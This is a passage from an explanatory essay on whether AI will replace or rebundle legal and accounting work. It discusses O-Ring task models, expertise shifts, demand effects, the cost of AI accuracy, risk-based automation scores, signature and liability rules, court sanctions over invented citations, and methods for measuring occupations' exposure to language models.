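The threshold is hard to use for forecasting because nobody has measured it for most jobs. Garicano acknowledges in the talk that there is little good research on which bundles will survive. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) also notes that direct evidence on how AI reshapes bundles within real projects is still limited.

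### When every task affects the value of the rest

A worker who loses most tasks to a machine may become more valuable by doing the others better. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) builds on a theory by the economist Michael Kremer, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the paper's model, output is the product of the quality of every task, so one badly done task spoils the whole. Workers divide a fixed amount of time among their tasks, so when a machine takes over a task at a given quality, they spend the freed time on the remaining ones. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

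A hypothetical lawyer has one unit of time for three tasks: researching the law, drafting a brief and planning the strategy. For simplicity, the quality of each task equals the time spent on it, and output is the product of the three qualities. Without a machine, the lawyer spends a third of the time on each task, and output is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.037. If a machine of quality 0.6 does the research, the lawyer can spend half the time on each remaining task, and output rises to 0.6 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.15. If the machine also drafts the brief, the lawyer can spend all the time on strategy, and output rises to 0.6 × 0.6 × 1, or 0.36. If the machine does all three tasks, output falls to 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216.

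| Tasks the machine does | Output at machine quality 0.2 | At 0.6 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| One | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.225 |
| Two | 0.040 | 0.360 | 0.810 |
| All three | 0.008 | 0.216 | 0.729 |

The machine does the research better than a lawyer who can spend only a third of their time on it, but output is highest if the lawyer keeps the strategy. If labour costs nothing extra, keeping the lawyer on strategy gives the highest output until the machine's quality exceeds 1, the quality of a person who gives the last task full attention. Comparing the machine with a professional who splits their time among three tasks therefore makes full automation look closer than it is.

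The amount a lawyer adds to the final result can grow as machines improve, but only up to a point. With a machine of quality 0.6, keeping the lawyer on the strategy adds 0.144 to what the machine would produce alone. The gain peaks at 0.148 when the machine's quality is two-thirds, then falls to 0.081 at 0.9 and about 0.01 at 0.99. Since a firm won't pay the lawyer more than the lawyer adds, it will dismiss the lawyer somewhat before the machine becomes better than the lawyer. Pay could rise for years and then fall quickly, much as Amodei's history of farming suggests.

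Firms can also adopt automation in jumps. Suppose the machine's quality is 0.5 and using it for a task costs 0.1 units of output. Automating only the research raises output by 0.088, which doesn't cover the cost. Automating both the research and the drafting raises it by 0.213, which covers the cost of both. More generally, Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may need to automate several tasks at once even when the technology improves smoothly. *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, reaches a similar result for cases where doing one task keeps a worker good at related ones. Automating the first few of these tasks adds little or nothing, because the worker still does some of them for practice. Automating the rest adds much more. A law firm that sees little benefit from its first AI tools could therefore be close to a large change.

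Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way. By a simple average, the lawyer in the example would be two-thirds replaceable, but the lawyer works as many hours as before and produces nearly ten times as much.

The size of that gain depends on two generous assumptions, that quality rises in proportion to the time spent on a task and that the firm wants the higher quality. Few tasks improve in that proportion. If quality equals the square root of the time instead, automating two tasks raises output from 0.192 to 0.36, which is less than double. And if clients were satisfied with the original 0.037, the lawyer could deliver it in about a tenth of the time, and the firm could employ far fewer lawyers.

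Some evidence suggests that workers shift their effort as the model assumes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) measured how exposed workers' tasks were to AI between 2010 and 2023. Higher average exposure reduced demand for labour. At the same average exposure, demand was higher when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers moved their effort to the others. Most of the study period came before firms used language models, which affect more of a lawyer's tasks at once than earlier AI did.

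A bottleneck can also last a long time and still disappear. According to AEI's *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies*, inventors had automatic telephone switchboards by the 1880s, but the number of operators connecting calls didn't peak until the 1930s, at about 180,000. The main changeover came in the 1960s and 1970s, and the last manual boards survived for another two decades. The need to fit the machines into the telephone system protected operators' jobs for most of a century. Whether bottlenecks in law and accounting will last as long depends partly on whether developers can remove one after another by training models on their failures, as Amodei expects.

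### Which expertise remains

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that pay and employment depend on whether automation removes the expert or the inexpert part of a job. They assume that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't do. They compare two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over between 1980 and 2018.

| Occupation in the United States | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
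|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Software left accounting clerks with the harder part of their job. It took over the skilled part of inventory clerks' job, which was tracking stock and computing prices, and left them with counting and stocking.

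To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson used a language-processing method to compare official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations and identify which tasks each had lost, kept or gained. They then rated each task's expertise by its vocabulary, on the theory that specialised tasks need rare words that belong to one field. Where an occupation's expertise rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18% and employment tended to fall. Occupations that lost tasks overall also tended to shrink. An occupation can therefore lose workers because there is less to do or because fewer people qualify.

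The number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because software made each clerk so productive that businesses needed fewer of them. Autor and Thompson rule this out in their model by assuming that a fall in price raises sales more than proportionally, but they acknowledge that saturated demand is a plausible alternative. That explanation seems to me at least as plausible for bookkeeping, because a business needs only one set of books however cheap they become.

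The same task can be easy for one worker and the most skilled part of another's job. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, give the example of software. AI relieves senior engineers of routine coding, so their pay should rise. For junior engineers, that coding is the most skilled part of the job, so entry-level pay should fall, although more people may enter the occupation. By the same reasoning, AI in law would favour a partner over a first-year associate who mainly reviews documents.

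This also threatens how professionals learn. Garicano describes an implicit trade in which juniors do dull work for low pay in return for training. AI takes over that work, leaving them with nothing to offer. Autor and Thompson expect other institutions, such as apprenticeships and legal clerkships, to eventually provide the experience. In the meantime, protecting a profession's senior jobs may do little for people trying to enter it.

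Autor and Thompson expect collaboration between people and AI to last where AI progress is slow, either because there is little money in improving the system or because human-level performance is too expensive. Elsewhere, collaboration may be a "brief waystation" before full automation. They are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will have jobs much like today's, and less certain about 2040 and 2050.

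### Firms can redraw the job

All these arguments become weaker if employers regroup tasks into different jobs. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, models how firms draw the boundaries between jobs. In the model, a job's wage reflects its most expert task, so a firm that has a lawyer file documents pays a lawyer's wage for clerical work. But if someone else does the filing, that person must reconstruct what the lawyer already knows. Firms set the boundaries where these two costs balance, and AI can change both.

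Automating part of a job tends to split the job if anyone can operate the machine through a standard interface. But if operating it requires knowledge of the case, the person who has that knowledge may take on more tasks, as when a lawyer drafts research memos with a model instead of delegating them. Gans finds that bundling can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. So a strong bundle that protects lawyers could eliminate paralegal jobs. Where the rules allow it, a firm could instead give a paralegal with good AI tools some of the lawyer's work.

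Redrawing jobs changes which skills employers reward. In an example from Gans's essay on the last ten per cent, a hospital where AI reads the images might combine advising other doctors and supervising the AI in one role, or give each task to a specialist. Freund and Mann (2025) estimate that in office jobs highly exposed to language models, people who specialise in processing information lose out, while those who are better at dealing with customers and coordinating work stay and gain. The same software could therefore help one paralegal and harm another, depending on their skills.

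### Whether demand grows enough

Whether people who keep some tasks also keep their jobs depends on how much more work clients want. Amodei said that people would do the remaining 10% of a job, and that this part "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do". Lichtenberg (2026) explains the two ideas behind the remark in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. The Jevons paradox describes how more efficient steam engines increased total coal use, because they made coal worth using for more things. Amdahl's law, from computer science, is that the slowest part of a system limits its speed, and here the slowest part is the person.

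Bank tellers are the usual example of demand making up for automation. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers each branch needed, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks could open more of them, as the Vanguard economist Adam Schickling (2026) explains. According to the economist James Bessen's figures, cited by the technology trade association CCIA, the number of tellers grew from around 500,000 to nearly 600,000 as banks installed about 400,000 machines between the 1980s and 2010. Teller numbers grew more slowly than total US employment.

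The teller example looks different after 2010. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts teller employment at just over 340,000, nearly 30% lower than in 2010, and finds that job postings have fallen by almost two-thirds. Its count for 2010 must be lower than Bessen's, but the decline is clear. The writer David Oks, quoted in the blog (Roughly) Daily, blames the iPhone. Cash machines automated one of the teller's tasks but left customers with other reasons to visit a branch, and mobile banking then removed many of those reasons. AI might likewise help an accountant serve more clients at first and later let those clients manage without an accountant.

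Law has room to grow among people who now go without a lawyer, but accounting has less room. A company files one set of annual accounts and one tax return, and lower prices won't lead it to file more. It may buy more frequent reports or more advice, but selling advice takes different skills from bookkeeping. Lichtenberg also notes that growing demand for legal services could benefit partners while first-year associates lose the document review that used to occupy them.

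Amodei warned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, which could disrupt the economy before demand and workers adjust. He said companies can do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with what they have, which "requires creativity". His remarks were more hopeful than his earlier forecasts but compatible with them.

Some economists look for new demand outside desk work. Alex Imas of the University of Chicago expects that as AI makes other things cheaper, people will spend more on services they value partly because a human provides them, such as teaching, care and live performance. Imas and a co-author found that the premium people pay for an exclusive good falls by half if a machine made it. Spending on human services could support total employment, but a redundant bookkeeper would have to become a carer or a teacher to benefit.

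According to Garicano, firms would keep finding new work for AI and people to share if an AI attempt at a task is worth more on average than it costs to prepare the task. Suppose that solving a small legal dispute is worth $500 and AI succeeds 80% of the time, so an attempt is worth $400 on average. Someone must first prepare the dispute for AI by collecting the facts, specifying the question and arranging to check the answer. If this costs $100, firms gain by offering the service, and they keep adding such work until computing power is scarce. People then still earn something, because their help saves computing power. If the preparation costs $450, nobody offers the service, and AI takes over the limited work that already exists.

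The model guarantees only that wages stay above zero, which may be far below what a paralegal earns now. If the preparation costs $390, only $10 of the $400 is left to pay for computing power, so saving some of that computing power is worth very little.

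## The case that people stay because errors are costly

Even when a firm could easily split a task off from the rest of a job, it may keep a person on it because AI makes mistakes. Preventing the last few mistakes can cost more than paying someone to catch them, and a mistake that reaches a client or a court can cost far more than automation saved in labour. So having AI assist a person could remain the cheapest way to do the work even after AI can do nearly all of it.

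### The price of the last few percent

The most detailed version of the cost argument is in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), by a mostly MIT group that includes Neil Thompson and Martin Fleming. In the paper's economic model, a firm chooses how accurate an AI system to build. Developers can raise accuracy with more training data, more training steps or a larger AI model, but each addition helps less than the one before. The cost of accuracy therefore rises ever more steeply as the system approaches perfection.

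The paper converts accuracy into labour saved by treating a task as the removal of uncertainty. Let *H* be the uncertainty before anyone starts, *A* the uncertainty left after AI has done its part, and *W* the uncertainty left after a typical worker has done the whole task. The share of labour AI saves is (*H* − *A*)/(*H* − *W*). Suppose someone must label a contract clause as standard or unusual, and both answers are equally likely. *H* is then 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If the worker would leave 0.10 and AI leaves 0.20, AI saves 0.49/0.59, or 83% of the labour. Once AI leaves no more uncertainty than the worker would, the firm has fully automated the task.

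Li and colleagues estimated the cost of accuracy by training an image classifier in 80 configurations. They estimated that a small system that chooses between two categories saves 80% of the labour. A system with four times the data, five times the training steps and a model twenty times as large saves 91%, but takes a hundred times as much computation to train. With 500 categories, the same expansion raises the saving from 35% to 75%.

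The firm adds the wages for the work left to people to the cost of the AI and picks the system with the lowest total. In a hypothetical example, a system that does 80% of a document-sorting task costs $20,000 a year, one that does 95% costs $40,000, and one that does all of it costs $80,000. The table shows the total yearly cost for firms that differ only in how much they now pay people to do the task.

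| Wages for the task now | AI does 80% | AI does 95% | AI does all | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $23,000 | $40,750 | $80,000 | No automation |
| $100,000 | $40,000 | $45,000 | $80,000 | Partial automation |
| $1,000,000 | $220,000 | $90,000 | $80,000 | Full automation |

Automating the last 5% of the task costs an extra $40,000, so it saves money only if people are now paid more than $40,000 for that 5%, or more than $800,000 for the whole task. If AI cost half as much, the threshold would fall to $400,000.

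Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 O\*NET tasks that depend on sight, such as inspecting luggage. They asked 3,778 people who knew the jobs how often workers make mistakes. A language model estimated how many decisions each task involves, and researchers checked the estimates. If every firm has to build its own system, full automation replaces 2.4% of the pay for this visual work and partial automation replaces 8.4%. People keep the other 89.2%. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the lasting outcome and "not merely a transitional phase".

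The conclusion depends heavily on each firm building its own system. If one system serves the whole economy, full automation replaces 95.8% of the pay, partial automation replaces 3.8%, and people keep 0.4%. Li and colleagues treat this case as an upper limit and note that AI services specialised by industry mostly don't exist yet. But general language models are already shared products, and thousands of firms match invoices in much the same way, so routine bookkeeping looks closer to the shared case than to the single-firm case. Valuing an unusual company looks less like the shared case, because a developer could spread the cost of automating that work over only a few customers.

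Partial automation may also leave people with very little to do. When firms in the same narrow industry share a system that stops short of full automation, it still does 93.4% of the visual work on average. If the same happened in accounting, a bookkeeper would need about fifteen times as many clients to fill the same hours.

Some of the model's assumptions favour partial automation. It assumes that the time a person still spends on a task shrinks in proportion to the remaining doubt. But a lawyer who must reread the whole contract to settle one doubtful clause saves much less time, and a firm in that position would be more likely to automate everything or nothing. The calculations also use one set of AI prices, although falling prices favour full automation. The estimates cover only visual work, so they don't show what share of legal or accounting tasks would be fully automated, partly automated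 or left to people.

Fleming nevertheless told a 2026 MIT conference that full automation applies to "a relatively small number of tasks", as Krass reports in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, an MIT summary. A separate MIT study, in which experienced workers rated AI's output on text tasks, offers some support. By late 2025, AI's work was usable without edits about 65% of the time, but its chance of reaching a "superior" standard never exceeded 50%, according to Fortune (2026). However, the same researchers expect AI's work to be usable without edits 80% to 95% of the time on most text tasks by 2029, and for many routine documents clients pay only for that lower standard.

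### Scoring the harm a mistake could do

Li and colleagues consider a system good enough once it errs no more often than a typical worker, however much harm an error does. In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, Gao and Huang (2026) try to account for that harm. For each of the 2,087 "detailed work activities" that O\*NET lists under its tasks, they rate how well AI could do it alone and how much harm a failure could cause. On the risk scale, 1 is an easily fixed typo, 3 is losing a client, 4 is legal action, and 5 is a death, a lost licence or a bankruptcy.

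Gao and Huang got these scores by giving the same instructions to four open language models released in 2024, then averaging and rounding the answers. A fixed table converts the two scores into an index, which they define as the probability that AI will take over the activity entirely within one to three years.

| What AI can do | Risk 1 or 2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 | Risk 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model can do it alone | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
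| It can do it with tools such as web search | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| It needs custom links to other systems | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| A person must take part | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each task gets the index of its lowest-scoring activity, and each occupation gets the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance. Only 4.4% of 923 occupations score 0.6 or higher, while 51.4% score below 0.3. Data scientists score highest, at 0.71. Lawyers and accountants are not among the top or bottom fifteen occupations the paper lists, but Gao and Huang use binding contracts and final audits as examples of work where risk should limit AI to assisting.

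The risk penalty accounts for much of this result. An activity that AI can do alone gets 1.0 at low risk but 0.3 at risk 4, and under the lowest-score rule, one risk-4 activity pulls down the score for the whole task. A one-point change in a single model's risk rating can be enough to lower the index. If three models rate an activity's risk at 3 and one at 4, the average rounds to 3 and the index is 0.7. If two rate it at 4 and the other two at 3, the average of 3.5 rounds to 4 and the index falls to 0.3.

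Gao and Huang chose these values themselves and call them heuristic. When they relaxed or tightened the penalties, the ranking of occupations barely changed (rank correlations with the original of 0.99 and 0.98). The scores themselves rose or fell, though, so the test supports their claims about which occupations are more vulnerable than others, but not a figure for how much work will stay with people. Legal responsibility is also counted twice, because the models' instructions classed final legal decisions as technically impossible for AI and also had the models score the risk.

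As a check, 31 experts rated 100 of the activities and largely agreed with the models about what AI could do. Where the models disagreed about risk, experts in law, ethics and management rated it higher, averaging 2.86 compared with the models' 2.51. Gao and Huang kept the lower scores because their table already penalises risk. The gap suggests that managers may limit the use of AI more than the models' risk scores imply, although the experts were only rating risk and did not decide whom to employ.

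Gao and Huang predict that a human reviewer will become a permanent, legally required part of the work. Yet they expect the penalties to collapse if AI becomes reliable enough, and say their capability scores will need updating within 6 to 12 months. The barrier in their model could therefore last only as long as AI is unreliable.

The accounting and consulting firm EY reached a similarly cautious result with a stricter test. It examined 18,796 O\*NET tasks and found fewer than 3% where AI could remove steps without increasing the risk of errors, as Gaál (2026) reports in *Fewer Than 3% of Work Tasks Can Be Simplified With AI*. Weighting tasks by employment, EY found that 27% might need stronger existing safeguards, 24% a redesigned workflow and 23% new checkpoints, with some tasks in more than one group.

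The 3% figure doesn't measure the share of tasks that AI can automate. A firm could have AI do every step of a task and add one human check at the end. That task would fail EY's test because the firm had removed no steps, even though it had removed most of the labour. Gaál's article doesn't explain how EY judged whether the risk of errors would rise, so the figure is hard to evaluate. EY also has a commercial interest in the answer. The two partners Gaál quotes run its AI services and its technology consulting, and redesigning workflows around human oversight is the kind of work that such consultants sell.

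### Who has to answer for the work

The law holds people and firms responsible for professional work, since a court can't suspend a language model's licence. In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer on the case, or the party if it has no lawyer, to sign every filing. By presenting the filing, that person certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal claims. The rule doesn't require a person to do the research or write the draft. In 2026 one state went further by requiring filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

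Other desk work has different rules, and some has almost none. The table gives the usual position in the United States.

| Work | Who must sign or certify it | Does the law require a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Brief filed for a client in federal court | A lawyer on the case | Yes, to sign and to make a reasonable inquiry |
| Audit of a listed company | The accounting firm, with a named partner responsible for the audit | Yes, to supervise and review |
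| Tax return prepared for a fee | The paid preparer, as well as the taxpayer | Only if the taxpayer pays someone to prepare it |
| Research report published by a broker | The analyst, who certifies that the views are their own | Yes, to hold and certify the views |
| Monthly bookkeeping | Nobody | No |

Tax rules mostly determine who is responsible for errors. A paid preparer who takes an unreasonable position that understates the tax can owe the government $1,000 or half the fee, whichever is larger. But taxpayers may prepare their own returns with software, and are then responsible for the result. These rules don't stop AI from replacing the preparer, as long as the client accepts that responsibility. Jobs that involve audits and court filings are better protected, since a company can't audit itself and in general only a lawyer can represent someone else in court.

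Courts are enforcing lawyers' duties more severely. In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a lawyer who was dishonest about citing four invented cases, though it also relied on other violations (Court News Ohio, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*, 2026). A New York federal judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). In Oregon, a federal court imposed sanctions of more than $100,000 on another lawyer (heise online, *AI hallucinations in court*).

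Penalties haven't stopped people from submitting AI-invented material to courts. The researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about such material held 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The software vendor Vaquill reports that it held 2,184 by 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 came from the United States. Part of the increase may come from courts getting better at noticing, and the database covers any party to a case, including people without lawyers. Even so, the cases show that making someone responsible for a document doesn't ensure that they read it carefully, so liability is more reliable at keeping a person answerable for the work than at keeping them doing it.

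### What could remove the person

Whether a firm should pay for a human check depends on how often AI errs, what an error costs and what share of errors the person catches. Suppose an error in a simple tax return costs $2,000 on average, and a reviewer who charges $20 a return catches three-quarters of the errors. The review pays for itself if AI makes errors in more than about 1.3% of returns. For a merger contract where an error costs $2 million and a review costs $600, the same catch rate makes review worthwhile until the error rate falls below 0.04%, or one contract in 2,500. Better AI weakens the case for review in both kinds of work, but high stakes can keep a reviewer on merger contracts long after firms stop paying for one on simple tax returns.

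Checking AI output currently takes a lot of time. In a June 2026 European Central Bank survey, AI users who produced no more than before most often blamed the extra time spent on review, according to EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains*. A 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library found that legal research tools that look up real documents still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time, though the article's tests predate current models.

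Software can do some of this checking without a person. It can search a legal database to confirm that a cited case exists, so citations of nonexistent cases, the error that has most publicly embarrassed lawyers, are among the easiest to catch. Judging whether a case supports the argument is much harder, and automated graders are still unreliable at it. Similarly, accounting software can confirm that the accounts balance but may not notice that someone has booked a personal holiday as a business trip.

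Insurance could also make it easier to drop the reviewer, because it would turn a rare, ruinous loss into a regular cost that a firm could compare with the reviewer's wages. But insurers need records of past losses to set a price, and AI errors may come in clusters. One accountant makes mistakes for a few dozen clients, whereas a model that misreads a tax rule can make the same mistake for every firm that uses it. Insurance also protects the firm's money better than it protects the person who signs the work, since it can't restore a suspended lawyer's licence.

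Lawmakers can stop requiring a human signature on a regulated task when they consider the risk small, as an example from medicine shows, though medicine isn't desk work. Utah has given limited regulatory immunity to a company whose AI renews prescriptions, according to Seampoint's *The Backstory Behind "The Distillation of Work"*. Seampoint, which has a commercial interest in the subject, describes such arrangements as deliberate exceptions for low-risk cases. Lawyers and auditors have an obvious interest in keeping their signatures mandatory and more political influence than bookkeepers, so their signature requirements may remain after the errors that justified them are gone.

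Even if the rules do not change, one person can sign for the work of many. Suppose a brief now takes an associate 18 hours to write and a partner 2 hours to review. If AI writes the brief and the partner spends 4 hours checking it, the firm satisfies Rule 11 with a fifth of the labour and no associate. A recent Delaware case shows how little a signatory may be involved. A federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities, and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for it, as Law360 reports in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

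How many filings one lawyer can cover depends on how much checking courts accept as a reasonable inquiry. If they insist that a lawyer read every cited case, each filing will still take hours of skilled work. If they come to accept a software check for most citations, one lawyer could sign many times more filings. Gao and Huang hypothesise, but haven't tested, that pay will shift towards people who can carry this kind of legal risk. That would again favour partners over juniors, whose work reaches the court under someone else's name.

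## How researchers measure exposure to language models

Any forecast of how far AI could take over desk work needs an estimate of how much of that work AI can speed up. Most such estimates derive from a test in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a version of which appeared in *Science* in 2024. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

### The halving test

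For each task, raters decide whether a language model would at least halve the time a worker needs without lowering the quality. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. Each task then falls into one of four classes. The accounting examples in the table are illustrations, not actual ratings.

| Class | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
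| E0 | The model saves less than half the time, or quality falls | Counting the cash in a client's safe |
| E1 | A general chatbot is enough to halve the time | Drafting a letter that explains a tax bill |
| E2 | A chatbot isn't enough, but software built around the model would be | Matching invoices inside a firm's own accounting system |
| E3 | The model must also be able to read or produce images | Copying figures from photographed receipts |

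Eloundou and colleagues merged E3 into E2 for their analysis. They call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary, but it was easy for raters to apply. In their trial ratings, AI could do the core of the work or nearly all of it in most tasks that met the threshold.

The imagined chatbot was weak by current standards. It could read no more than 2,000 words at a time and had no information about recent events. A long contract would have exceeded the word limit, so a rater could count reviewing one as E1 only by overlooking that limit.

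### From tasks to a job's score

An E1 task scores 1 and an E0 task scores 0. An E2 task gets partial credit, *δ*, because somebody still has to build or buy the software. Setting *δ* to one half gives the beta score that most later studies use. Eloundou and colleagues also report a lower bound, alpha, which gives E2 tasks no credit, and an upper bound, zeta, which gives them full credit.

An occupation's exposure is the sum, over all its tasks, of the share of working time a task takes multiplied by the task's score:

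exposure = Σ (share of time × score)

Suppose an accountant spends 40% of their working time on E1 tasks, 30% on E2 tasks and 30% on E0 tasks. Their exposure is 0.40 + 0.30*δ*, which is 0.40 when *δ* is 0, 0.55 when *δ* is 0.5 and 0.70 when *δ* is 1. If "highly exposed" means a score above 0.5, the accountant is highly exposed only when *δ* is more than one third. The table compares this accountant with two others, also invented.

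| Accountant | Time on E1 | Time on E2 | Time on E0 | Score, no credit | Score, half credit | Score, full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Second | 55% | 0% | 45% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Third | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

All three have a beta of 0.55, but the second could save time today with an ordinary chatbot, while the third would notice little change until someone connected a model to the firm's systems. After that, every part of the third's job could be affected.

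Partial credit for tasks that need additional software also made a large difference in the original study. According to the human ratings, only 3% of US workers had more than half their tasks exposed to a chatbot alone. Counting the tasks that need additional software in full raised the figure to as much as 49%, and counting them as half gave the often-quoted estimate of 19%.

Researchers must also decide how much each task counts. Eloundou and colleagues gave O\*NET's core tasks twice the weight of its supplemental tasks, regardless of how long they take. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) estimates each task's share of work time from O\*NET's surveys, which ask workers whether they do a task and how often. It converts each answer into a yearly count, such as 260 for a daily task, and divides that by the total for the occupation. On this measure, the three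 largest tasks take up about 31% of the average job, so a rating error on one of them matters much more than the same error on a minor task.

O\*NET doesn't include data on how long tasks take, so Bouquet and Sheffi assume that all tasks in an occupation take equally long to do once. If an accountant spends half an hour every working day on reconciliations and 40 hours once a year on annual accounts, the annual accounts take 24% of the time spent on the two tasks, but their estimated share is 0.4%. Trials, audits and company valuations are also rare and long, so the estimated time shares are less reliable for senior professionals than for clerks.

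### How reliable the ratings are

Eloundou and colleagues had people rate O\*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities and some of its tasks, and had an early version of GPT-4 rate all 19,265 pairs of a task and an occupation. The human raters were the researchers themselves and contractors who had judged model output for OpenAI. They knew the models well but not necessarily the jobs, and mostly didn't see which occupation an activity belonged to. Yet the same activity can apply to very different jobs. Carrying out financial transactions, for example, applies both to a casino cashier who cashes cheques in person and to an online merchant who emails confirmations.

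People and GPT-4 agreed on 66% of the classifications behind beta. They agreed 81% of the time on whether a task belonged in E1, but each put about 15% of tasks in that class, and two raters choosing at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. The scores for whole occupations match better because errors on individual tasks partly cancel out.

The raters had particular trouble with two kinds of task common in legal and accounting work. One was negotiations and meetings, where several people would have to change their habits before AI could save time. The other was decisions where a rule or norm calls for human judgement.

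Later tests suggest that the ratings depend heavily on who or what assigns them. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research lab of the AI company Cohere, describes a replication in which Yin and colleagues gave the original rubric to three newer models, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, and found a 3.6-fold gap in average exposure. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that combine mental and physical work.

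The same model can also give the same task different labels. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) changed only the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers, and more than 20% of the labels changed. When they gave the models news articles and research abstracts about each task, fewer than 1.6% changed. That makes the ratings more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate, since a model that works from the same sources each time will repeat any errors in them.

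### Abilities, observed use and simulated work

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans developed an older method that uses O\*NET's descriptions of the general abilities each occupation needs, such as written comprehension or manual dexterity, instead of rating tasks one by one. They linked advances in AI to these abilities, so an occupation scores highly if it relies on abilities in which AI has advanced. The method can't show which parts of a job are affected, because an ability like written comprehension matters both for checking a routine lease and for working out what a worried client has left out of a letter.

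The ability scores in common use date from 2021, before ChatGPT. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), which compares AI exposure with working conditions, uses them alongside beta but treats the two as covering different technology. An analyst who picks one score is therefore also choosing which kind of AI to study. Lund and colleagues report a finding by Frank and colleagues that scores from a decade of exposure studies correlate only weakly with one another, and some correlate negatively. Differences in the technology covered may help explain this.

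Records of what people do with AI avoid some of this guesswork. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI*, match work-related use of Claude in August and November 2025 to O\*NET tasks and call the result observed exposure. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) give the full formula in *Who Counts as Exposed?* A task scores zero unless it appears at least 100 times in the usage data and has a beta of at least 0.5 in the 2023 ratings. A task that meets both conditions scores

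½ + ½ × (automated uses ÷ all observed uses)

Automated uses are conversations in which people hand the task over to Claude, plus all traffic through the API, which connects Claude to other companies' software. If a task appears in 300 conversations, including 60 in which people hand it over, and 100 times through the API, the automated share is 160 out of 400, and the score is 0.7. An occupation's observed exposure is again a time-weighted average, but Massenkoff and McCrory asked Claude to estimate the share of time spent on each task.

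The condition on beta, called a feasibility filter, gives a score of zero to any task that GPT-4 rated E0 in 2023, even if accountants used Claude for it thousands of times. The filter excludes little so far, because E0 tasks account for only 3% of observed use, but it could exclude more as models learn to do things that seemed impossible in 2023. Because beta helps determine observed exposure, observed exposure can't serve as an independent check on beta.

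By the beta measure, models could help with 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while observed exposure is 33%. Massenkoff and McCrory attribute such gaps to weaknesses in the models, legal limits, missing software and the need for human checks. Some of the gap also comes from the method, which gives assisted use half weight, so a job in which people used Claude as an assistant on every task would score only 50%. Records of Claude use also leave out work done with other products, including the specialised legal tools that many lawyers use.

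Massenkoff and McCrory report that different choices of weights hardly change the ranking of jobs. They also find that the government's growth forecast for an occupation is 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in observed exposure, whereas beta alone has no such relationship. This is modest support for the observed exposure measure, since the relationship is slight and the forecasts may be wrong.

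In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) have a language model play a worker, list the steps of a task, and estimate how long each step takes now and how much of that time a chatbot would save. They run the simulation three times for each task and use the middle result.

A hypothetical bank reconciliation takes an hour: 10 minutes to export records from the firm's system, 20 to match entries, 20 to ask colleagues about unexplained payments, and 10 to write a note. A chatbot saves 15 minutes on the matching and 5 on the note. That is a third of the total, so the task fails the halving test with a chatbot alone. If software also exported the records, the saving would reach half an hour, and the task would belong in E2. The main remaining obstacle would be asking colleagues about payments, which takes 20 of the 30 minutes left.

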